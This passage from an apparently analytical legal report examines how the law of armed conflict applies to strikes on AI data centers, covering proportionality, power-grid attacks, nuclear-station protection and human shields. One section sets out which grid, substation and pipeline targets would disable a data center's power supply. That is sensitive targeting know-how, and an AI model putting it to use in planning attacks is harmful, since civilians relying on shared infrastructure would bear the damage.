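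For both academics and officers, Americans and non-Americans differed greatly in how much they agreed among themselves. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers, which is a little surprising because both governments take the more permissive view of dual-use buildings. A country's legal position on what to count evidently doesn't determine how many deaths its officers will accept. Daniel Statman, a philosopher on the team, helped draft the Israeli military's code of ethics and often lectures to its officers, but the finding is based on the survey answers.

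Two written scenarios can't reproduce a real targeting decision. The law professors Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen raised this objection to an earlier survey by the political scientist Janina Dill, whose scenarios they said left out the wider military situation. Dill replied in Just Security's *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* that even after a commander has considered all the context, someone must still decide how much loss of life the military gain is worth. Her reply also applies to *Unreliable Protection*. Shared training, intelligence reports and legal advisers might make real officers agree more than the survey suggests, but they don't provide a standard for weighing civilian deaths against military gain.

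Some of the disagreement may come from policy preferences. In an earlier experiment on targeted killings, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 331 lawyers and legal academics responded to relevant facts, but their judgments also tracked the policies they preferred. *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* surveyed 3,000 American citizens and found that they preferred attacks on military targets to attacks on civilian ones, much as the rule of distinction requires, though it is easier to agree on that general principle than on an acceptable number of civilian deaths.

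*In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article by members of the original team, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, offers a more practical approach: examining how an armed force reached its decision and whether it investigated the harm afterward. A court could check both without deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

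### Relying on the rule for protection

For a defender, the experiment's most important finding is that competent people who are trying to follow the law can reach different decisions about the same attack. Suppose one commander would accept up to five civilian deaths to destroy the targeting software in the invented data center, and another would accept up to 12. In the city, where ten deaths are expected, the first would call off the strike and the second would go ahead. In the desert, where five are expected, both would attack. Being in the city protects the project only if the first commander is in charge, and the defender cannot know who will be.

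The survey included no Chinese or Russian officers, so an American planner can't use it to predict how either country's commanders would judge a strike on a data center in Virginia. It also didn't cover strikes on AI projects, but its findings on disagreement probably apply to them, because the military advantage would be even harder to estimate than in an ordinary attack. Officers who agreed on the civilian harm could still differ widely over the value of stopping the project.

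The defender also has little control over the attacker's forecast. A government that expects its rival's AI to bring permanent dominance may see so much advantage in stopping it that almost no number of civilian deaths would seem excessive. The law should restrain this reasoning, because the advantage has to be concrete and direct. But the attacker's own lawyers would apply that test before the strike, and any outside review would come later. Lawyers also disagree about whether civilians count for less if the defender is using them as human shields.

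A defender could publish the number of nearby residents and the names of the hospitals that rely on the site. This would make the harm easier to foresee, and an attacker who ignored the information would have a weaker legal defense. But if the defender could have put the military work somewhere else, the same list might be evidence that it was using the patients to shield that work.

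## When AI projects draw on the public power grid

A missile that hits a data center endangers the people inside and next door, but hitting the center's electricity supply can harm people in another town that shares the same power lines.

The power supply is easier to hit than the computers. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its transformers or generators, and that reinforced construction and air defenses may not protect this equipment.

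### Where an attacker could cut the supply

Power stations feed high-voltage lines, which carry electricity to a *substation*, where transformers lower the voltage. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, large AI data centers need a substation nearby, even if they start out on their own power. If a substation serves only the data center, an attacker could destroy it without cutting off electricity to the rest of the town. A strike farther up the line, on a shared substation or a power station, could black out everyone that facility serves.

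An attacker has a duty to choose the less harmful attack, so it should usually target the data center's own substation first. But that substation might be better defended, or the attacker might not know which substation serves the data center.

Even a strike on the building alone could disturb the grid, because electricity supply and demand must balance from moment to moment. A one-gigawatt campus uses about a tenth as much electricity as New York City. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports warnings from grid operators that the system was not built for the sudden loss of one massive facility. *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* cites a case in Virginia in which 60 data centers dropped off the grid at once and the region narrowly avoided power cuts.

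A short blackout would do little to delay a training run, because developers regularly save the model's progress and can resume when the power returns. Backup generators could also keep a site running, although Epoch AI finds that generators at the largest AI data centers increasingly fall well short of full demand. To set a project back by months, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace. If that equipment also supplied a city, the city could face months of power shortages. Bombs that short-circuit the grid for a day would harm civilians less but would hardly delay the project.

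The grid operator also influences who loses power. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the state's grid operator disconnect customers using more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. After an attack on a power station, the operator could switch off a data center to keep homes supplied. A government that considered the AI project vital might instead cut power to homes to keep the data center running. An attacker trying to predict civilian harm would have to guess which would happen.

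### Three ways to supply a data center

A data center can get its electricity from the grid, its own power plant, or both. The industry calls on-site generation *behind-the-meter* power because it sits on the customer's side of the utility's meter. The table shows who would lose power in each case.

| What the attacker destroys | Grid supply only | Own plant and grid connection | Own plant only |
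| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substation serving only the data center | The data center, unless its backup generators can carry the load | Nobody, if the plant can carry the full load | No such substation in use |
| Substation shared with the public | The data center, homes, hospitals and water works | Homes, hospitals and water works; the data center can run on its own plant | Homes, hospitals and water works; the data center is unaffected |
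| Plant at the data center | No such plant | Nobody, if the grid can carry the full load | The data center, unless it has enough backup |

A data center with both its own power plant and a grid connection is the hardest to stop, because an attacker has to disable both. If the attacker cuts the grid supply at a shared substation, civilians lose power just as they would if the data center had no plant. They might even be worse off, since the data center could keep running while they waited for repairs.

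If an AI project has no grid connection, an attacker gains nothing against it by blacking out the city, but people may still live near its power plant. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a data center in Virginia that runs entirely on eight gas turbines, some of them a few hundred feet from homes. A strike on the turbines would not cut off electricity to those homes, but it might set the homes on fire.

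Most on-site plants burn natural gas, so a project that leaves the electricity grid may still share a pipeline with the public. About 60 percent of American households use gas for heating and cooking. If the attacker cuts a branch line that serves only the data center, nobody else loses gas, but a strike on the main pipeline could leave homes without heat. An attacker might still prefer to strike the pipeline rather than the plant, because on-site plants often consist of many small machines, such as the 813 generators in Meta's planned plant in El Paso, Texas.

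### How many AI sites have their own power

Most large AI sites still rely mainly on the grid. *Bypassing the Grid*, Michael Thomas's mid-2026 report for the energy data firm Cleanview, identified 59 American data centers that planned to generate about 90 gigawatts of their own power, more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity. But only four were operating, with about two gigawatts between them.

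By November, Cleanview counted 4.9 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity operating at data centers and 15.8 gigawatts under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The total planned was over 115 gigawatts. Cleanview changed its tracking method in October (Thomas, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, 2026), so comparing these figures with earlier ones doesn't give an exact growth rate.

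These totals include plants with and without a grid connection. The best available split comes from Schneider Electric, an equipment maker that was tracking 40 gigawatts of on-site projects in March 2026. Eighty percent had stated plans to connect to the grid and 20 percent had stated plans to stay off it, according to Argus Media's *Behind-the-meter buildouts hurt grid* (2026). In July, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reported a separate count by Occam Edge, an infrastructure-risk analysis firm, of 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply, totaling 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity.

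Some of the most important AI sites will start operating without the public grid. In September 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, reported that OpenAI was about to start operations at an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. Anthropic's main Texas campus will also have more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation. *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (Thomas, 2026) describes an Amazon site in West Texas with permits for 7.65 gigawatts.

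Many data centers that generate their own power will probably join the grid later. Amazon designed its West Texas campus to do so when a connection becomes available, and Colossus 1, an xAI data center in Memphis that began on mobile turbines, has already connected. Epoch AI expects almost all such data centers to connect at some point. An attacker's options at a given site could therefore change within a few years.

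Companies build their own power plants to get electricity sooner. Thomas reports that a grid connection in Northern Virginia's main data center district can take up to seven years, while a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year. Nothing in the reports suggests that companies leave the grid to spare civilians from an attack, or join it to use them as protection.

### Iraq in 1991

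Most accounts of attacks on dual-use objects begin with the 1991 Gulf War, according to Hathaway and colleagues, when an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electrical system after Iraq occupied Kuwait. The US Air Force's survey of the campaign estimated that Iraq lost almost 88 percent of its generating capacity. Planners had wanted pilots to spare the generator halls so that Iraq could restore power faster after the war, but many bombs hit the halls.

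The loss of electricity stopped water pumps and sewage treatment, and people drank from contaminated rivers. A Harvard team that visited that spring predicted that at least 170,000 children under five would die over the following year from the delayed effects of the crisis. A larger international team later surveyed households and estimated about 47,000 excess deaths among young children from January through August. The demographer Beth Daponte estimated in 1993 that the war's effects on health had killed 111,000 Iraqis of all ages, compared with about 3,500 civilians killed directly in the fighting.

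These estimates cover different groups and periods, and none separates the effect of the power cuts from the effects of trade sanctions, the uprisings that followed the war, and shortages of medicine in hospitals. Researchers have also become more cautious about Iraqi mortality data in general because of later work. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated a 1999 survey of child deaths, although that survey mostly concerned the sanctions years. Disease after the bombing probably killed far more civilians than the bombs did, but the estimates can't show precisely how many deaths the loss of electricity caused.

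No international court ruled on the strikes. The Pentagon defended them as lawful because the grid also served Iraq's military, while Human Rights Watch questioned whether the military gain justified the harm to civilians.

Ethiopia bombed a new Eritrean power plant at Hirgigo in 2000, before it was in regular service. In 2005, a majority of the commission set up to settle the two countries' claims found the attack lawful. It reasoned that power stations usually count as military objectives because a state at war needs electricity for communications, transport and industry. It made an exception for plants separated from the general grid whose uses could not affect the state's ability to fight.

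An attacker who bombs a power station on the national grid can point to the bases and factories it supplies as justification. If a plant supplies only one AI data center, the case for attacking it depends on that data center's military role.

### Serbia in 1999

NATO first attacked Serbia's power supply with carbon-fiber bombs. On the night of May 2, the bombs cut electricity to about 70 percent of the country, but engineers restored much of it within a day or so. Later that month NATO switched to explosives, which did more lasting damage and left parts of Belgrade short of water.

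Human Rights Watch estimated that the whole campaign killed about 500 civilians, but there is no accepted estimate of deaths from the power cuts. The outages were much shorter than those in Iraq, and the campaign ended in June, before cold weather could make them more dangerous.

NATO said that its strikes on the power grid disrupted Yugoslav military command. Its spokesman, Jamie Shea, also said that Serbs could have their water and electricity back if their president accepted NATO's conditions. Under the targeting rules, only disrupting military command counts as a military advantage, so a state that blacked out a city to make its rival abandon an AI project would have the same difficulty justifying the attack.

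The lawyers who reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against opening an investigation. None of the five incidents their report analyzed in detail was an attack on the power grid, so it offers little guidance on whether the grid attacks were lawful.

### Ukraine and the 2024 arrest warrants

Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's power system in October 2022. Hathaway and colleagues cite a study that identified 223 instances of strikes on power infrastructure over the next seven months. Millions of people lost electricity, water or heat in life-threatening winter cold. As in Serbia, no count of indirect deaths is widely accepted, and these deaths would be hard to separate from those caused by displacement, damaged hospitals and the rest of the war.

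After a strike on a power station in April 2024, President Vladimir Putin said that such attacks affected Ukraine's military industry directly. Some of the electricity did go to arms factories, but the attacks were hard to justify legally because much of the electricity went to homes and because the attacks continued across the country through the coldest months.

In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet. In June it issued two more, for Sergei Shoigu, who was defense minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff. The warrants accuse all four of directing attacks at civilian objects, causing clearly excessive civilian harm, and committing inhumane acts as a crime against humanity. They cover strikes from October 2022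 to at least March 2023.

The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects. Even if some of the installations were military objectives, they said, the expected civilian harm would still have been clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. By this reasoning, proof that a power station supplied an arms factory or a military AI project would not be a complete defense, and bombing the station in winter could still be a crime.

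Warrants require less evidence than a conviction. Russia rejects the court's authority, so a trial of any of the four is unlikely. The warrants also concern a nationwide campaign over a winter. A single strike on a substation serving one data center and a few streets would be easier to justify, because the attacker could connect the loss of power to a particular military gain.

### Nuclear power stations and Article 56

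Several technology companies want nuclear power for AI. Meta has agreed to buy 2.1 gigawatts from existing plants owned by the energy company Vistra and is backing new reactors from Oklo and TerraPower. Fermi America, a Texas developer, plans four large reactors for its own campus. Those reactors are years from receiving permits, and the campus's first two gigawatts will come entirely from gas.

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations. An enemy may not attack a nuclear station, even one that is a military objective, if the attack could release dangerous forces, such as radiation, and cause severe civilian losses. The ban goes beyond the proportionality rule because a larger military advantage can't justify breaking it. It also protects other military objectives at or near the station if striking them could cause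 such a release.

The exception for nuclear stations applies only if the station supplies electricity "in regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. The second condition is hard to meet, because an attacker can usually cut the transmission lines instead. Even if both conditions are met, the attacker must take all practical precautions to avoid releasing radioactive material, and the proportionality rule still applies.

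Cutting the power lines to a nuclear plant is also dangerous, because a reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down. Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupied in March 2022, has repeatedly lost all outside power and had to run its cooling pumps on diesel generators. An attacker who cuts the lines to stop a data center must therefore consider whether the plant could lose its cooling.

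The United States rejects the view that Article 56 is customary law. It accepts that an attacker must consider the release of radiation, but only under the ordinary rules of distinction, precautions and proportionality. In the American view, a sufficiently important military gain could justify an attack that Article 56 would forbid. The ICRC takes a middle position, holding that customary law requires attackers to take particular care to avoid releasing dangerous forces.

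The American position could leave American reactors less protected. Additional Protocol I binds its members toward one another, and the United States has not joined, so China would not owe it the treaty's special protection in a war between them. An American lawyer who claimed the same protection under customary law would be contradicting the United States' stated view.

### Lasley's forfeiture argument

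Lasley (2025), in *Commingled Nuclear and Cyber Facilities*, argues that a state can forfeit a nuclear facility's protection by putting it on the same computer network as a center that develops cyberweapons. His example is the Idaho National Laboratory, which does nuclear research and has a large cybersecurity division. Lasley cites speculation that the laboratory contributed to Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. This speculation doesn't prove that the laboratory's reactors share a network with weapons developers, but the legal argument doesn't depend on the example.

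Starting from the definition of a military objective, Lasley argues that the whole system becomes dual-use, and therefore a military objective, if the two facilities' networks are so mixed that an attacker can't tell them apart. Physical distance matters less than the shared network. An attacker would have to decide case by case how thoroughly the networks had merged.

Lasley also considers a state that connects the facilities specifically to protect the cyberweapons. The nuclear facility might then serve as a shield, but he concludes that an enemy could not attack it alone, because destroying it would leave the weapons intact and bring no military advantage. The enemy could still attack the cyberweapons center. Lasley compares this with 1991, when Iraq parked two fighter jets beside the ancient temple at Ur. The United States said the jets remained a lawful target and that Iraq would be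 responsible for damage to the temple, but chose not to bomb them.

The word "forfeit" overstates the result. Lasley says that an attack on a dual-use nuclear facility must still comply with Article 56 and must not cause severe civilian losses. Article 56 protects nuclear stations even when they are military objectives, so calling a station dual-use doesn't remove its special protection. The station loses only its ordinary protection as a civilian object, so an enemy may attack it in ways that don't risk a serious radioactive release.

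In his shielding argument, Lasley goes further and calls collateral damage to the nuclear facility acceptable. This claim is harder to defend because, under the treaty, one side's use of shields doesn't release the other from its duties toward civilians. He also doesn't discuss the treaty's exception for power stations that support military operations, which offers a more direct way to argue that a particular station has lost its special protection.

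Article 56 also covers fewer places than he suggests. Among nuclear sites, it protects only those that generate electricity. Research reactors and enrichment plants such as Iran's Natanz do not have this protection, so they cannot lose it, although the ordinary rules still require an attacker to weigh the harm from any radiation released.

### Reactors that supply AI data centers

Lasley's argument is weakest for a data center that buys nuclear power through the grid. A contract with a station 200 miles away doesn't connect the data center's computers to the reactor's controls, so they don't share the network his argument relies on. The electricity also mixes with power from other sources on the way, and the data center could probably keep running if the reactor shut down. An attacker would struggle to show that the station directly supported military operations, let alone that bombing it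 was the only feasible way to stop the data center.

The argument has more force if one company runs a reactor and a data center on the same site and connects their control systems, because a cyberattack on the data center might then spread to the reactor. Lasley recommends separating the networks and installing firewalls, among other measures, which would make sense at such a site even if his view of the law is wrong. An attacker who wanted only to stop the computers could still disable the power line between the two buildings, so the reactor would keep its special protection in most cases.

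A data center beside a nuclear reactor might gain legal protection from attack. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania. If such a campus became a military objective in a war between parties to the treaty, Article 56 would forbid a strike on it that could cause a radioactive release from the reactor and severe civilian losses. To be exempt from this ban, the attacker would have to show that the campus gave regular, significant and direct support to military operations and that no other feasible attack would end that support.

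Under Article 56 of the treaty, a nearby nuclear station could protect a strategic AI project better than a neighborhood of apartment blocks would, because the attacker couldn't simply argue that the military gain outweighed the expected deaths. The article also tells states to try to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear stations, except for weapons that only defend the station. A government that moved a military AI project next to a reactor to keep the project safe would be disregarding that instruction, and people living nearby would bear the risk if the enemy attacked anyway.

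## The duty to separate and the human-shield charge

The instruction to keep military objectives away from nuclear stations is one case of a broader duty. Additional Protocol I requires a state that may come under attack to consider the civilians around its own military sites. A separate, much stricter article forbids the state from using those civilians as protection.

### Article 58 and Article 51(7)

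Article 58 contains the *duty to separate*. A state must try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives "within or near densely populated areas", and take any other precautions its civilians need, such as building shelters. These duties apply only "to the maximum extent feasible". Lawyers call these measures passive precautions, because they protect civilians from someone else's attack.

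The *shield rule* in Article 51(7) forbids a state to use the presence or movements of civilians to protect a military objective from attack. The rule has no exception for cost or military need, and it applies even if the civilians volunteer. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes shielding a war crime, but only in wars between states. Merely failing to separate civilians from military objectives is not a crime under the statute, as *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) points out.

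| | Duty to separate, Article 58 | Shield rule, Article 51(7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a state must do | Keep military objectives and civilians apart | Never use civilians to protect a military objective |
| Exceptions | Anything that isn't feasible | None |
| Does a breach require intent? | No | Yes |
| Who or what it covers | Civilians and civilian objects | Civilians |
| War crime under the court's statute | No | Yes, in wars between states |

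The row on intent comes from Marco Sassòli's *The obligation to take feasible passive precautions* (2016). Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, argues that the defender's purpose determines which rule it has broken. A government has violated the duty to separate if soldiers and civilians end up side by side because it took too little care of its people. If it wanted the civilians there to ward off an attack, it has used human shields.

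Sassòli also treats the shield rule as an absolute limit on what a government may call unfeasible. A government may call a move to a remote site unfeasible because the site has no electricity, but not because it lacks the civilians who discourage an attack on the present one.

### Hiding among civilians and shielding behind them

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes two ways a state can shield a target, by moving civilians to it or by moving it to civilians. Either is illegal if the state does it for protection. An AI project would normally involve the second, because it is easier to rent a hall near existing housing than to build new housing around one.

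The crime of using human shields doesn't seem to require an actual attack. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Human shields* quotes a 2004 judgment in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, which says that the ban protects detainees from exposure to danger as well as from harm. People living in their own homes are in a different position from detainees, but the reasoning applies to them too. If a human shield deters attack, nobody is hurt, so it would make little sense for the law to require an attack before the ban applied.

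An army might also mix with civilians to avoid detection. Sassòli gives the example of soldiers who would be "sitting ducks" in open country. When deciding what is feasible, their commander may count the benefit of putting them in a town where the enemy can't pick them out. But the commander may not put them there in the hope that an enemy who finds them will call off the attack to spare the townspeople.

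The same distinction applies to computers. An army is hiding if it spreads its software across thousands of rented servers so that the enemy can't locate it, but shielding if it expects the enemy to locate the software and counts on the people in the building to prevent an attack. Hiding is a plausible explanation for a small military workload in a cloud region, but much less plausible for a gigawatt training campus, which anyone can see in a satellite photograph. Civilians next door can't conceal a project whose location the enemy already knows, although they might still conceal which of several buildings holds the military work.

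### People and property

The rule against human shields prohibits using civilians, but not civilian objects, to shield military targets. Sassòli calls this difference subtle but crucial, because a rule that also covered objects would ban camouflage, which often means making a military object look civilian or putting it in a barn.

Sharing servers with a bank therefore differs legally from building beside an apartment block. Suppose a ministry rents space next to the bank's machines because it thinks an enemy would hesitate to interrupt millions of card payments. On Sassòli's reading, it has used the bank's property and business as protection, which the shield rule doesn't forbid. It may still have violated the duty to separate, which also covers objects. If the ministry instead chose a building beside apartments because it thought an enemy would hesitate to kill the residents, it would have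 used human shields.

Two groups complicate this division. The technicians inside a shared data center are people, so a ministry that relied on their presence to prevent an attack would violate the shield rule even if nobody lived within miles. Hospital patients in another town who depend on the data center are also people, but the treaty refers to the "presence or movements" of civilians, as does the Red Cross's account of the customary rule (reproduced in HR Voices' *Rule 97. Human Shields*). Patients 50 miles away are not present at the data center in any ordinary sense, so a prosecutor would have to stretch the wording to include them.

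Lasley, who wrote about nuclear laboratories that share networks with cyberweapons developers, thinks the shield rule may also cover objects. He notes that the Red Cross commentary connects the rule with Article 12(4), which forbids using medical units as shields. But Article 12(4) is arguably evidence against his reading, because the treaty would have less need for a separate rule about medical units if the shield rule already covered buildings and equipment. Article 12(4) could still matter for AI, since a government that put military servers in a hospital's computer room to protect them might violate it directly.

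### Four cases

In each of these invented cases, the country is now at war and the AI project has become a military objective.

A military that rents cloud space for its low price is not shielding, because it would accept an empty building at the same price. Whether it has violated the duty to separate depends on what else it could afford. A. P. V. Rogers, who edited the British military manual, wrote that countries worried about expense were among those that insisted on the words "to the maximum extent feasible". Cost is a good defense for a poor country that can't pay for its own data center, but not for a rich country that shares a building with a hospital group to save 5 percent, since a slightly more expensive building is still a practicable choice.

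If a defense ministry rejects a remote site that it could afford, it may still have met its duty to separate. The site might have depended on a single fiber-optic line, or been too far away for software that must respond within milliseconds. Such reasons count because many states define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Without any such reason, the ministry has probably violated Article 58, but it hasn't necessarily used human shields, because officials may have wanted a shorter commute rather than protection from attack.

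A leaked memo recommends keeping the project in the city because the enemy won't accept hundreds of civilian deaths. If the people in charge acted on the memo, they used human shields, and they have little defense under Article 58 either. On Sassòli's reading, a memo that mentioned only bank outages would not prove shielding. If officials wrote the memo in peacetime, a prosecutor would probably have to show that they kept the project in place for the same reason after the war began, because the law of armed conflict didn't apply before then.

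If a private company builds in a suburb and the military becomes a customer years later, the company's choice of site breaks neither rule, because the company was not a party to a conflict and its building was not a military objective when it chose the site. The government takes on the duty to separate when it brings in military work. It must consider whether that work could run somewhere else and, if not, how to protect the neighbors, such as with shelters or an evacuation plan. Knowing that the neighbors are there does not amount to using them as shields, but officials would be doing so if they later turned down a practical chance to move because they thought the neighbors were deterring an attack.

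### What would prove intent

A project's location near homes proves little by itself about whether its owner intended to use civilians as a shield. W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, wrote that armies have long housed troops in towns for reasons such as hygiene, morale and communications, and that the practice "should not necessarily be viewed as sinister". Cloud companies also have ordinary reasons to build near customers and power lines.

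The records of the decision would be much better evidence. An investigator would want the list of sites that officials compared, the reasons they gave for rejecting the alternatives, and any estimate of civilian deaths. An estimate would be incriminating if officials listed the deaths among a site's advantages, but not on its own, since a careful government would make one to reduce the danger. The investigator would also have to connect the document to the decision, because a junior analyst might have written it without any minister reading it.

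How a government acts when civilians could leave is also evidence of whether it is using them as shields. Human Rights Watch accused the Tamil Tigers, a rebel group in Sri Lanka, of preventing civilians from fleeing the fighting. A government that canceled an evacuation of the streets around a data center after an enemy's warning would invite the same accusation, unless it could show that leaving by road was more dangerous than staying home.

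Timing can also help show why a site was chosen. Lasley cites a report that when coalition leaders in the 1991 Gulf War said publicly that they would not target religious sites, Iraq began using such sites even more to protect military equipment. Mosques and temples are objects, so this doesn't show that Iraq used human shields there, but moving equipment to places the enemy has promised to spare is good evidence of motive. If a rival announced that it would never bomb a building within a mile of a school, and a ministry then moved its AI work to such buildings, the ministry would have difficulty arguing that it moved for another reason, such as cheap electricity.

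### How strong the duty to separate is

Article 58 is addressed to the parties to a conflict, so strictly speaking it applies only once a war has begun. But the Red Cross commentary says states should take some of the measures in peacetime, such as keeping certain buildings out of particular places. McKenzie and Massingham make a similar point about digital infrastructure in *Taking care against the computer*, since most of the work has to be done in advance. A government can't build a separate data center in the hours before an attack, so a duty that began with the war would do very little to protect civilians nearby.

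That is a strong practical argument, but states have not acted as if they accept it. Sassòli observes that defense ministries, barracks and weapons factories can't leave a city when war breaks out, so a real duty to separate them from civilians would have to appear in peacetime planning laws, and he knows of none that contain it. The British manual even allows military headquarters in urban areas when military necessity requires it, though it tells decision-makers to give weight to the danger to civilians.

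Many delegates objected to the duty at the conference that drafted the treaty. France argued that its population was so dense and widespread that it could comply only by giving up the defense of its territory. Switzerland, Austria, South Korea and Cameroon also insisted that the duty must not stop a state from organizing its defense as it thought necessary. Supporters got the duty into the treaty, but it binds states only to the extent feasible.

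Several states narrowed the duty further when they joined the treaty. Switzerland and Austria made reservations that subordinated Article 58 to the defence of their national territory, although Switzerland has since withdrawn its reservation. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Algeria declared that "feasible" allows for military considerations or the means available. Parks went further and concluded that the provisions were "not obligatory" and little more than admonitions.

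Courts and investigators have taken the duty more seriously. In 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal described Article 58 as customary law and said that no state appeared to contest it. The drafting record makes the claim that no state contested it hard to accept, at least for the part about densely populated areas. But an international inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia applied that part, finding that South Ossetian fighters clearly violated the duty when they fired from homes while civilians sheltered in the basements.

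A fighter can choose another firing position in minutes, whereas a ministry may need years to replace a building it put up in peacetime. The duty to separate is therefore strongest when a government is deciding where to put something new, and a cloud contract gives it many such choices. Moving software to another region is much easier than moving a barracks, so a government that renews its contract for a shared city site has a weaker excuse than one with an old headquarters downtown. For a training campus with hundreds of thousands of chips, the main opportunity to choose a site away from civilians comes before construction.

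*Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*, a 2017 article, argues for a stricter duty. It argues that technology now makes it easier for defenders to separate or protect civilians, so more precautions should count as feasible, and that states should criminalize some failures to take them. In 2013, however, law professor Eric Jensen wrote that states had not found it feasible to separate military and civilian computer systems, and that many armed forces were putting more of their systems alongside civilian ones. This behavior is better evidence of what governments prefer than of what they can do.

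### Three precautions for data centers

The Iranian strikes on Amazon led Just Security to suggest what the duty to separate might require of a military that uses the cloud. Its analysis distinguishes three measures:

1. *Separate facilities.* The military avoids data centers that host civilian data or services, including those of other government agencies. North Korean attacks on South Korea's separate defense data center in 2017 did not affect civilian services.
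2. *Separate modules.* If the military needs a private company's technology, it keeps its classified data physically apart from civilian data. Amazon sells the Pentagon modular data centers, self-contained units that troops can take to places with little infrastructure.
3. *Separation from critical civilian data.* If the military has to share, it avoids data centers that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

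Separate facilities protect the other tenants best, but they may be the least feasible. Israel's argument that its own data centers can't match those of the large technology companies is plausible for frontier AI but much less convincing for ordinary files, which a government can store on its own machines without the newest chips.

Modules suit software that an army runs in the field. They would not hold a training cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips, and placing one in the yard of a commercial data center would do little to protect the other customers. Just Security did not establish whether Amazon's Gulf sites had any such modules.

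The third measure is the easiest to adopt, because a military could ask its cloud company to keep military work out of buildings that serve hospitals. But the company would have to know what its customers do with their machines, and a hospital's software might depend on another company's service that runs in the same building as the military's work. Separating the two also leaves an attacker with fewer expected deaths to weigh, so a government that obeys Article 58 can make its own project easier to attack lawfully.

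None of the three measures necessarily helps people who live nearby. A ministry could move its AI work from a shared hall to a dedicated one in the same suburb, which would fully separate its data but leave the apartment blocks just as close. To protect the residents, it would have to choose a different location or prepare shelters and evacuations.

McKenzie and Massingham apply the rule about dense populations to computer networks, arguing that its wording could cover a crowded network as well as a crowded city. They recommend separating military and civilian networks where possible, but accept that complete separation sometimes won't be, because both depend on the same cables. They also suggest digital markings that would let hostile code recognize protected systems, much as a red cross on a roof identifies a hospital. Such a marking might keep a cyberattack from spreading to a hospital's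 servers, but it would not protect them from a bomb aimed at the machines beside them.

It is also unclear who must act. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions require strict physical separation, and whether the state that hosts the data center, the state that benefits from it, or the company that runs it is responsible for extra protection. Article 58 refers to civilians under a state's control. If the American military rented servers in Dubai, the UAE would control the surrounding streets, while the United States would control the decision to rent. Only the UAE could organize an evacuation, but it might not know that the American work was there.

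### Who has raised the charge

Moffett and Travers came closest to accusing states of shielding in their March 2026 post for Opinio Juris. They asked whether militaries that use the same cloud as hospitals and schools risk using civilians "as a digital shield". They argued that the law forbids states from putting a munitions factory in a residential area and that the same standard should apply to military computing. They concluded that states must physically separate military data centers from civilian ones.

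Moffett and Travers's comparison with a munitions factory makes Article 58 sound stricter than it is. States must avoid placing such a factory among civilians only as far as feasible, and Sassòli lists weapons industries among the things that cities already contain. Moffett and Travers themselves note that most data centers stand in less populated industrial zones. They are mainly concerned about tenants who share the same computers, and the shield rule protects tenants' property least.

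Moffett and Travers also say that the mixture "actively invites" attacks on a society's digital infrastructure. If that is right, civilians are in greater danger but are not working as a shield. A government could still intend to use them as one and be wrong about the effect. Nothing in the post shows that any government intended this, and they put the point as a question.

Two other lawyers raised related concerns in The Intercept without alleging that anyone used human shields. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, said that putting military systems on a shared commercial cloud "could itself raise legal concerns", particularly if it made a strike more likely or increased the foreseeable harm. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, warned that data centers were further merging military and civilian infrastructure. He said this, combined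 with looser American and Israeli rules for the use of force, could expose more of the economy and society to attack. Both concerns fit the duty to separate better than the shield rule, because neither depends on the defender's intent.

Nobody appears to have replied directly to Moffett and Travers. Just Security's analysis from the same month answers them indirectly by treating shared military clouds as a question of feasible precautions. It says too little is public to judge whether the United States or anyone else met its obligations in the Gulf. A military could also answer that it shares machines to get better computing, as Israel has argued. That would be a good defense against a charge of shielding if the records supported it, but only a partial defense under Article 58, because a military that needs a company's chips doesn't necessarily need the ones next to a hospital's data.

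Iran had an obvious interest in making the human-shield accusation, but it said it struck the data centers because of their supposed military role and in retaliation. No government is known to have been formally charged with using a data center's neighbors or customers as human shields.

### How much shielded civilians count

Civilians whom a state uses as shields against their will keep their full protection, and an attacker must still take precautions to avoid harming them. The dispute is over whether the attacker may give their deaths less weight when deciding if the expected harm is excessive.

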